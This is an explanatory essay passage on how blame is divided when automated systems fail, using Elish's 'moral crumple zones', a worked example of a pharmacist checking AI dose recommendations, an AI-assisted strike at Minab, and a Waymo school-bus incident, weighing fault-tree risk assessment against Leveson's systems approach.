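In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash. Just as the metal protects the driver, the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, even after having little control over what happened. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot handed control to the pilots.

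The one-at-a-time calculation attributes 100% of the failures to whoever makes the last check, because a perfect last check would have stopped every one. The hospital's pharmacist gets 100% even though her review prevents a net 3,225 wrong doses per 100,000 recommendations. She would still get 100% if she halved all her error rates.

Applying the opportunity condition makes the calculation fairer. If the hospital showed the 1,300 wrong recommendations she accepted to other pharmacists, with the same time limit and information, and nearly all of them missed the same 900, those 900 would be attributed to the design of the review. Her oversight failures would be the other 400 and the 475 correct doses she made wrong, or 49% of the total instead of 100%.

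The remote worker in Michigan is an obvious candidate for a crumple zone because a one-word wrong answer is easy to report and understand, while the design of the worker's screen is not public. At Minab, blaming the officers who approved the target could protect the software's maker, while blaming the AI could protect those who demanded so many strikes so quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. If so, the officer who gave the final approval may have had authority over the decision without a real opportunity to check the target.

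### How risk assessors can reply

Part of Leveson's criticism applies only to crude risk assessments. A fault tree or event tree can include an interaction as a conditional probability, as long as the analyst knows about it. As with the 737 MAX crew and the false alarms, an analyst could estimate how often officers skip a check because they believe the software has done it.

The assessor can also point out that a hospital has a limited budget, and knowing that the model, its servers and the pharmacist interact does not tell it where to spend the money. In the example, eliminating capability errors prevents about 12 times as many wrong doses as eliminating random faults. This comparison is useful even though the shares add up to 172%, because the hospital can choose between changes without dividing up blame.

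This reply works for decisions that an organisation makes thousands of times and can check afterwards. It is weaker for interactions that nobody has thought of. A fault tree drawn before August 2025 would probably not have had a branch for a car that passes a school bus to be considerate to it. Leveson's method is better suited to finding such a branch, because analysts start from the rule the car must obey and work out how each control could fail to enforce it. Engineers can then use a fault tree to estimate how much the new branch matters, if they have the data.

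For a single accident, her objection to shares holds. Investigators can establish that a change would have prevented it, or probably would have, without assigning anyone a percentage of the blame. The NTSB does something close to this. Koopman explains that its reports usually identify several contributing causes and make separate recommendations to, for example, the manufacturer, the fleet operator and the regulator. For the Austin incident, one recommendation might concern what remote workers can see, another whether a car may pass an extended stop arm on one person's word, and a third when a company must suspend service after repeated violations. Waymo could act on all three without anyone deciding how much to blame the worker in Michigan.
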